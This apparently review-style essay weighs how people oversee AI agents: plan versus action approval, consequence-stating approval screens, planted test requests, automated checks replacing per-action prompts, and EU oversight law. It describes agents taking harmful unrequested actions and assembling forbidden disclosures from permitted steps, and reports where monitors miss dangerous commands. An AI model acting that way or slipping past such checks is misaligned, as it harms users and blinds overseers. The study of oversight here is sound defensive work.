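*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared letting users edit an agent's plan with letting them review each action. In the experiment, 248 participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5, a language model that is now old, for six simulated everyday tasks. Three tasks were chosen because the agent's plan for them was sound, and three because it was flawed. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent started, some could approve or change each action as it worked, some could do both, and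 some could do neither.

| Share of correct results | Neither | Reviewed actions | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchanging currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Involvement made no reliable difference overall, because its effects differed from task to task. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. People who reviewed only actions had no way to add the missing transaction. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, which nobody could have seen in the plan. Reviewers could catch only the errors that were visible at the stage they reviewed.

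Editing also damaged sound plans. Their average quality fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the results in the alarm task got worse too. This is a reason to be cautious about the 39% figure, since people who push back on many plans aren't necessarily improving them.

Involving people in the plan also did not make their trust more accurate. After seeing the plan, participants said whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome. Those who could change nothing trusted 87% of the sound plans and 86% of the flawed ones. Across the four groups, participants' trust matched the plan's quality only about half the time, whether or not they could edit the plan.

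He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as mistaken unless the plan was flawless, which is somewhat unfair to the participants. In a task about paying off a credit card, the plan was imperfect, but the agent still reached the right result 78% of the time without help, so trusting it was reasonable. Their measure of trust in the finished result is better, because it depends on whether the result was correct. By that measure, people judged correctly about 65% of the time in all four groups. Involvement also made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

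Plan review may work better in real use than in the experiment, where participants worked on tasks that someone else had written. People planning their own trip know things about it that the agent doesn't. But newer agents probably write sound plans more often, so there is less for users to fix and a greater risk that their edits will introduce errors. An assistant could reasonably show its plan when the user is likely to have something to add, and still ask again before an action that the user can't undo.

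### When permitted actions add up to something unwanted

Approving actions one at a time can also miss a disclosure that results from several actions together. Suppose the user has told the assistant to keep a client's price confidential. The assistant reads the client's contract to find an address, copies some passages, including the price, into a file of trip notes, and then asks to email the notes to the colleague at the destination. The user allows it to read files, write notes and email that colleague, but together the three actions would disclose the price. The user can't tell this from a prompt that names only the file and the recipient.

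In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed an approval screen for such cases. It repeats the user's original restriction word for word, shows the exact action, and states its combined effect, for example that an attachment contains data from a restricted source. Users can open the recorded events behind each statement. Separate software records these events, rather than relying on the agent's own account. When the agent writes a file, the software links it to everything the agent used to make it, even if the agent copied very little.

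Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers each review 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Different groups saw different amounts of information.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved, out of 120 | Safe requests approved, out of 120 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 (55%) | 110 (92%) | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 52 (43%) | 108 (90%) | 23 seconds |
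| The exact action, the restriction and a log of earlier events | 39 (33%) | 105 (88%) | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 (24%) | 103 (86%) | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the true benefit could be zero. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the new screen and 7 of 30 with the log.

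When people saw the full screen instead of the short description, they were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (sensitivity, d′, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8) and also readier to refuse (the response criterion fell from about 0.8 to 0.2).

The full screen took about 17 seconds longer than a short description. If one request in 100 were unsafe and the effects stayed the same, users would spend about an extra hour and a half for each unsafe approval they avoided, or $46 at $30 an hour. In that time they would also refuse about 19 more safe requests, if the small fall in safe approvals is real. The full screen would then be worthwhile for disclosing a client's price but not for reserving a room. With unsafe requests that rare, people would probably become less attentive than the volunteers, for whom half the requests were unsafe.

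A wrong summary of consequences can mislead people. In a separate test without human reviewers, the software behind the screen detected 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but mistaken summary could itself cause automation bias, and they have not yet tested whether people would notice one.

### What else to ask for

A designer can also change what the user has to do before approving an action. The table below omits general reminders that an agent can make mistakes, because similar warnings had no reliable effect when people chose between drafts.

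| Form of request | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives their own view first | Inferred from experiments on AI advice | The user does part of the task they wanted to hand over |
| Accepting and refusing take equal effort | Inferred from experiments on typed corrections and written reasons | More alternatives to review |
| The request states the consequences | Tested on a simulated agent | About 17 seconds per request, and dependence on the summary |
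| The user writes a reason for rare, high-stakes approvals | Inferred from students' decisions about AI suggestions | About 22 seconds per request |
| Planted test requests, with feedback | Proposed for agents, with some support from puzzle experiments | Interruptions, and surveillance of reviewers |

Asking for the user's view first is meant to prevent anchoring. A user booking a trip shouldn't have to plan all of it to give that view, so the assistant could ask for just the fact that matters most. The user has to think of the date if the assistant asks "What date do you need to arrive?" before showing the plan, but may just agree if it shows a date and asks whether it is right. Asking first works only when the user has an answer in mind, so it suits questions about dates and recipients better than questions about a folder of forgotten files.

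Making a plan as easy to reject as to accept has a drawback too. If users can reject a plan with one click and leave the assistant to propose an alternative, they may reject sound plans on a whim and then have to review another one.

Reviewers should have to give written reasons only for decisions that come up rarely. At 22 seconds each, written reasons for 100 prompts a day would take a reviewer 37 minutes, and the reviewer would soon start pasting a stock phrase. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest asking more pointed questions at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on. Such questions are harder to answer with a stock phrase like "worth adding", but they did not test this suggestion on agents.

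They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who misses one could take a break or get more training. Reviewers would also learn from the feedback what they missed, which users of agents usually don't find out. Planting harmful requests would also make them less rare, which gives reviewers a reason to look more carefully. If one real request in 500 is harmful and the designer plants one in every 100, reviewers see six times as many.

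Judging one person takes many planted requests, though. Someone who catches 8 out of 10 might have a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, and at one test per 100 prompts, ten tests would take 1,000 prompts. Reviewers may also come to assume that any alarming request is a test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to evaluate staff, and that people may then try to improve their scores instead of their reviewing.

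### Whether people should approve routine actions at all

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans so that users no longer have to approve each action. An automated check now reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. The agent then tries another route or asks the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on.

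Mitchell and colleagues worry more about the reviewer, because they think using agents wears away the attention and skill that oversight requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge pointed out that automating most of a job leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over demands skill, but an operator who no longer does the work loses the practice that maintains it. She concluded that automating a job increases the training its operators need. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want people to do some tasks regularly without AI, rotate between kinds of work, take enforced breaks and give reasons for important approvals.

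The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for whatever doesn't require human judgment, and limits within which an agent can act without approval. They disagree mainly about whether removing the routine prompts is enough, or whether users also need help to stay capable of judging the rest.

Anthropic's best evidence comes from comparing individual cases in its planted-command study. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed. Asking people to approve everything as well would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Hossain and colleagues found similar evidence in a separate test. When their software blocked suspicious actions automatically, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of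 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104.

Anthropic's case is weakest where it compares the check with ordinary approval prompts, which are numerous and may not explain what a command would do. A well-designed request about a few important actions might do much better. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the study.

Its evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, the rate of such actions across all sessions would be the same if the systems flagged sessions with the automated check 2.6 times as often as those with manual approval. Users also chose which mode to use, so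 the two groups may have been doing different work.

The strongest support for Mitchell and colleagues comes from the students who made better decisions about AI suggestions when they had to write reasons. There is less evidence that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which developers say they feel distant from the code they have to review, and studies of people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays. Neither the interviews nor the studies track whether people who review agents catch fewer errors after months of reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues also don't estimate how much of an agent's benefit people would lose by regularly working without it. A developer who works without the agent one day in ten gives up roughly a tenth of its benefit.

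Bainbridge's argument is a poor reason to keep routine prompts. People keep their skills by doing the work, and someone who approves 97 out of 100 commands with a click does very little of it. Removing those prompts may also help users review the remaining ones. If 10 of 5,000 actions are harmful and an automated check refers 50 to the user, including 9 of the harmful ones, then 18% of what the user sees is harmful instead of 0.2%. The user has more reason to look closely at each action and more time to do it. But those 50 will include the hardest cases, and a user who hasn't worked on the system for a year may not understand them. Unaided practice is therefore most worthwhile for professionals whose approval is supposed to protect other people, and least worthwhile for someone moving their own hotel booking.

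### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. They must also be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article covers high-risk uses such as selecting job applicants, but would not usually cover an assistant that rebooks trips.

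A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

The duties to let people interpret and override the output are a better reason to state an action's consequences and make refusing it easy than the requirement on automation bias is. A provider might try to meet that requirement with a notice that people tend to over-rely on AI, but a notice may not be enough. The students in Skitka's flight simulator already knew that their aid was fallible, and most followed its wrong directives anyway.
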